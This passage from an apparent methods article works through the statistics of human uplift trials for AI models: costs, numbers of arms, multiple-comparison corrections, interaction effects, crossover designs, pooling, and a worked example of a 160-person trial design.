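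The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Most of the costs were fixed, so a trial four times as large would cost less than four times as much. According to METR's account, money is a smaller obstacle than finding staff who can run such a trial well. For comparison, it gives the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, as $2.9 million. However, developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, while a trial of a new model needs new participants.

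### What each extra arm costs

If the number of participants is fixed, each added arm leaves fewer people in the others. The example below assumes 160 participants and a 10% success rate among controls.

| Arms | People per arm | Success rate needed in another arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 27% |
| 3 | 53 | 31% |
| 4 | 40 | 35% |
| 8 | 20 | 46% |

A full factorial trial of three tools has eight arms and could reliably detect a difference between two arms only if one had more than four times the other's success rate.

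More arms mean more comparisons, and each comparison can produce a significant result by chance. If researchers test three models that provide no uplift at the 5% level in three separate trials, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. With seven models it is about 30%. Comparing all the models with one control group lowers these figures somewhat, because the comparisons are no longer independent.

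The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons, each result has to be significant at the 1.67% level, and distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate requires 262 people per arm instead of 196. A trial of one model needs 392 people in total, and a trial of three models with a shared control group needs 1,048.

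Published studies differ in how they handle multiple comparisons. Zhang and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among significant results, in their analysis of participants' behaviour. Active Site did not correct its results for four separate tasks, reasoning that each tested a distinct laboratory skill. Its one significant result, on growing cells among people who attended nearly every session, had a p-value of 0.025, above the 0.0125 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for four tests would have set. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that strict corrections can hide real risks and want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

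Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on who will act on the results. If one company will strengthen safeguards when any of three comparisons is significant, it should either correct for all three or accept more false alarms. If three companies each act only on the comparison for their own model, each can reasonably test at the 5% level. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by naming one main comparison before the trial, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends.

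A shared control group saves people because every comparison reuses it. Researchers can also make it larger than the other arms. With k treatment arms of n people each and a control group of c people, the variance of each comparison is proportional to 1/n + 1/c. For a fixed total, this is smallest when

c = √k × n.

With 160 people and three treatment arms, that means about 58 controls and 34 people in each treatment arm. Compared with four arms of 40, this lowers the standard error of each comparison with the control group by only about 3%, and it makes comparisons between treatment arms less precise. The formula assumes that results vary equally in every arm, but they vary less when success is rare. If 10% of controls and 30% of people in each treatment arm succeed, the best control group is only about 13% larger than each treatment arm.

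### Why interactions need so many more people

Researchers often add arms to find out whether a model helps more when testers also have another tool. Suppose a two-by-two trial tests model M and tool T with n people per arm, and each person's result has variance σ². Each arm's average then has variance σ²/n.

The main effect of M is

½ × [Y(K + M) − Y(K) + Y(K + T + M) − Y(K + T)].

Multiplying an arm's average by ½ divides its variance by four. The four arms together therefore give a variance of 4 × ¼ × σ²/n = σ²/n, and the standard error is σ/√n.

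The interaction is

Y(K + T + M) − Y(K + T) − Y(K + M) + Y(K).

The interaction estimate uses the same four averages as the main effect but without the factor of ½, so its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is 2σ/√n, twice that of the main effect.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. To detect an interaction as large as the main effect, researchers have to halve the interaction's standard error, which takes four times as many people as detecting the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, they have to divide its standard error by four, which takes sixteen times as many. When about 20% of people succeed overall, a trial needs roughly 500 people to detect a main effect of 10 percentage points, 2,000 to detect an interaction of 10 points and 8,000 to detect one of 5 points.

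*Principles and Guidelines* advises planning for about four times as large a sample to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect, which is right only when the two effects are the same size. In the earlier example with an open-weight model, M had a main effect of 22.5 points and an interaction of −15, so detecting the interaction would take nine times as many people. In the software example, the main effect was 25 points and the interaction was 30, so it would take slightly less than three times as many. A three-way interaction as large as the main effect takes sixteen times as many.

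The effect of M for people who already have T is easier to estimate than the interaction. Its variance is 2σ²/n, so detecting it takes twice as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. This effect usually matters most for a release decision, so researchers can often do without a precise estimate of the interaction.

### Getting more information from each participant

A pass-or-fail outcome discards information about how close people came to passing. Suppose performance follows a bell curve and a model shifts everyone up slightly. If half of the participants pass, a trial that records only passes needs about 1.6 times as many people as one that records the full score. If only 5% pass, it needs about 4.5 times as many.

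Active Site recovered some of this information by analyzing individual steps, but reaching later steps matters less if people still cannot finish. People who fail early also never attempt the later steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the task into independent segments that everyone attempts, even if they failed the previous one. Researchers then have to supply whatever the failed segment should have produced, which gives participants help that an attacker would not get.

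Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not seek statistical power, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much. They prefer detailed observations of each step. Such observations can show where a model helps and where its advice fails, but a study of ten people cannot give a reliable estimate of uplift to compare with a safety threshold. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants or to compare each participant's results across conditions.

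In a crossover design, each participant works both with and without the model. If ρ is the correlation between a participant's two results, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 people in a crossover provide as much precision as 400 in separate arms.

Starting half of the participants with the model, which Amazon did not do, balances out practice effects but does not remove carry-over, which occurs when people later use what the model taught them. Suppose the true uplift is 20 points and carry-over adds 8 points to the control scores of people who start with the model. Practice effects aside, the group that starts without the model shows an uplift of 20 points and the other group shows 12, for an average of 16.

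Carry-over makes crossover designs unsuitable for a trial like Active Site's, because participants who have learned to grow cells keep that skill when they switch arms. Crossovers work better for short tasks with separate answers, like the written questions that ten participants answered in Zhang and colleagues' study. Even then, adding questions cannot replace recruiting more people. If uplift varies between novices with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average uplift across ten people has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many questions they answer.

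### Pooling, dropping arms and testing with agents

Hierarchical Bayesian models combine weak results from several tasks by treating the tasks' effects as related. They pull each estimate towards the average, and the least precise estimates move furthest. Active Site's hierarchical model changed the estimated ratio for the core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), mainly by drawing on results from tasks in which the AI arm did better. Combining tasks this way is reasonable if AI models help with all laboratory work in similar ways, but it is less convincing for DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong advice.

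Pooling across AI models carries a greater risk in a safety test, because it can hide part of the danger of an unusually dangerous model. Suppose three models have estimated uplifts of 4, 5 and 30 points, each with a standard error of 10, and the true uplifts of such models have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The hierarchical analysis would pull each estimate halfway to the average of 13, lowering the third from 30 to 21.5. Researchers should publish the separate estimates as well.

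A fractional factorial design leaves fewer toolkits to set up and supervise, but it does not reduce the number of people needed to estimate a main effect, because the precision of that estimate depends on the total sample size.

Researchers can also start with many arms and drop the least promising ones at an interim analysis. With 160 people, they could put 20 in each of four arms, drop two arms and divide the remaining 80 people between the other two. Those two would finish with 60 people each, instead of the 40 they would have if all four arms continued. But results from 20 people are unreliable. If one toolkit has a true success rate of 30% and another 15%, the better one will tie or trail at the interim analysis about one time in six. A toolkit that survives is also likely to have been lucky, so its early results exaggerate its effect.

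Interim analyses require participants to start at different times. Active Site randomised everyone in one batch, so it had nobody left to reassign. Two batches would have doubled the laboratory time from eight weeks to sixteen. METR's account suggests that a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting people as new models appear, might suit a period when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers could drop old models from such a trial and add new ones, provided they compare each model only with controls recruited at the same time.

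AI agents can try out many toolkits before any person does. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that agents could serve as low-cost pilot participants, exposing badly designed tasks or unintended shortcuts. The practitioners saw this as a complement to human trials, since agents may not behave as people do. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes why replacing people with models is statistically attractive. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, 100 people give about 52% power, while 1,000 simulated responses give more than 99.9%.

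That power is only useful if simulated responses resemble human ones. If a toolkit raises agents' success rate by 30 points and people's by 15, running more agents only gives a more precise estimate of the agents' 30-point gain. The best toolkit for agents may also not be the best for people. Agents are more useful for eliminating toolkits that don't work and checking the difficulty of computer-based tasks. They cannot show how often novices will succeed in a laboratory, the figure Active Site most misjudged when planning its study.

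### A trial with 160 people and three tools

Suppose a developer has 160 participants and wants to study its new model M, an open-weight model and specialised software. In the earlier three-tool example, 10% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 40% when they also had the open-weight model and the software, and 55% when M was added. If attackers can already get the other two tools, the release decision depends mainly on the 15 percentage points that M adds.

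The table shows the power to detect those 15 points. The graded columns assume that scores follow a bell curve and that success means reaching a pass mark.

| Design | Pass or fail, two-sided test | Graded score, two-sided test | Graded score, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms of 80 | 48% | 67% | 77% |
| Two arms of 65, plus 30 people with the internet alone | 41% | 58% | 70% |
| Four arms of 40 | 27% | 40% | 52% |
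| Eight arms of 20 | 16% | 22% | 33% |

None of these designs reaches 80% power. The best compromise has 65 people in each of the two main arms and 30 in the arm with the internet alone. Its main outcome should be a graded score. A one-sided test at 5% is defensible because the developer only needs to know whether M makes people more capable.

Adding the third arm lowers the power of that test by 7 points, but without it, a small gain from M could mean either that AI barely helps with the task or that the existing tools already provide most of the help. Thirty people are too few to estimate a ratio precisely, because only about three would succeed, but they are enough to detect the 45-point gap between the internet alone and the full toolkit. The researchers should commit to testing the effect of M first and the 45-point gap second, and to claiming the second result only if the first is significant.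 They can then test both at 5% without a correction, and should publish both estimates whatever the results.

With this design, the developer will not learn how much M helps someone who has only the internet. It also cannot separate the open-weight model's contribution from the software's, estimate any interaction or calculate Shapley values. It cannot compare novices with experts either, so it should recruit only the group that best matches the threat. The developer could first have agents run all eight combinations to check whether the software makes any difference. If it doesn't, the developer can leave it out and avoid training people to use it.

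The study would have a 30% chance of missing a 15-point effect, so a non-significant result would not show that M is safe to release. The developer should therefore also set a margin for an equivalence test. If the task is short and written, the developer can increase power by keeping the 30 people in the internet-only arm and having the other 130 work both with and without M. If each person's two results have a correlation of 0.3 and carry-over is small, power would rise to about 83%, even for a two-sided test of passes and failures.
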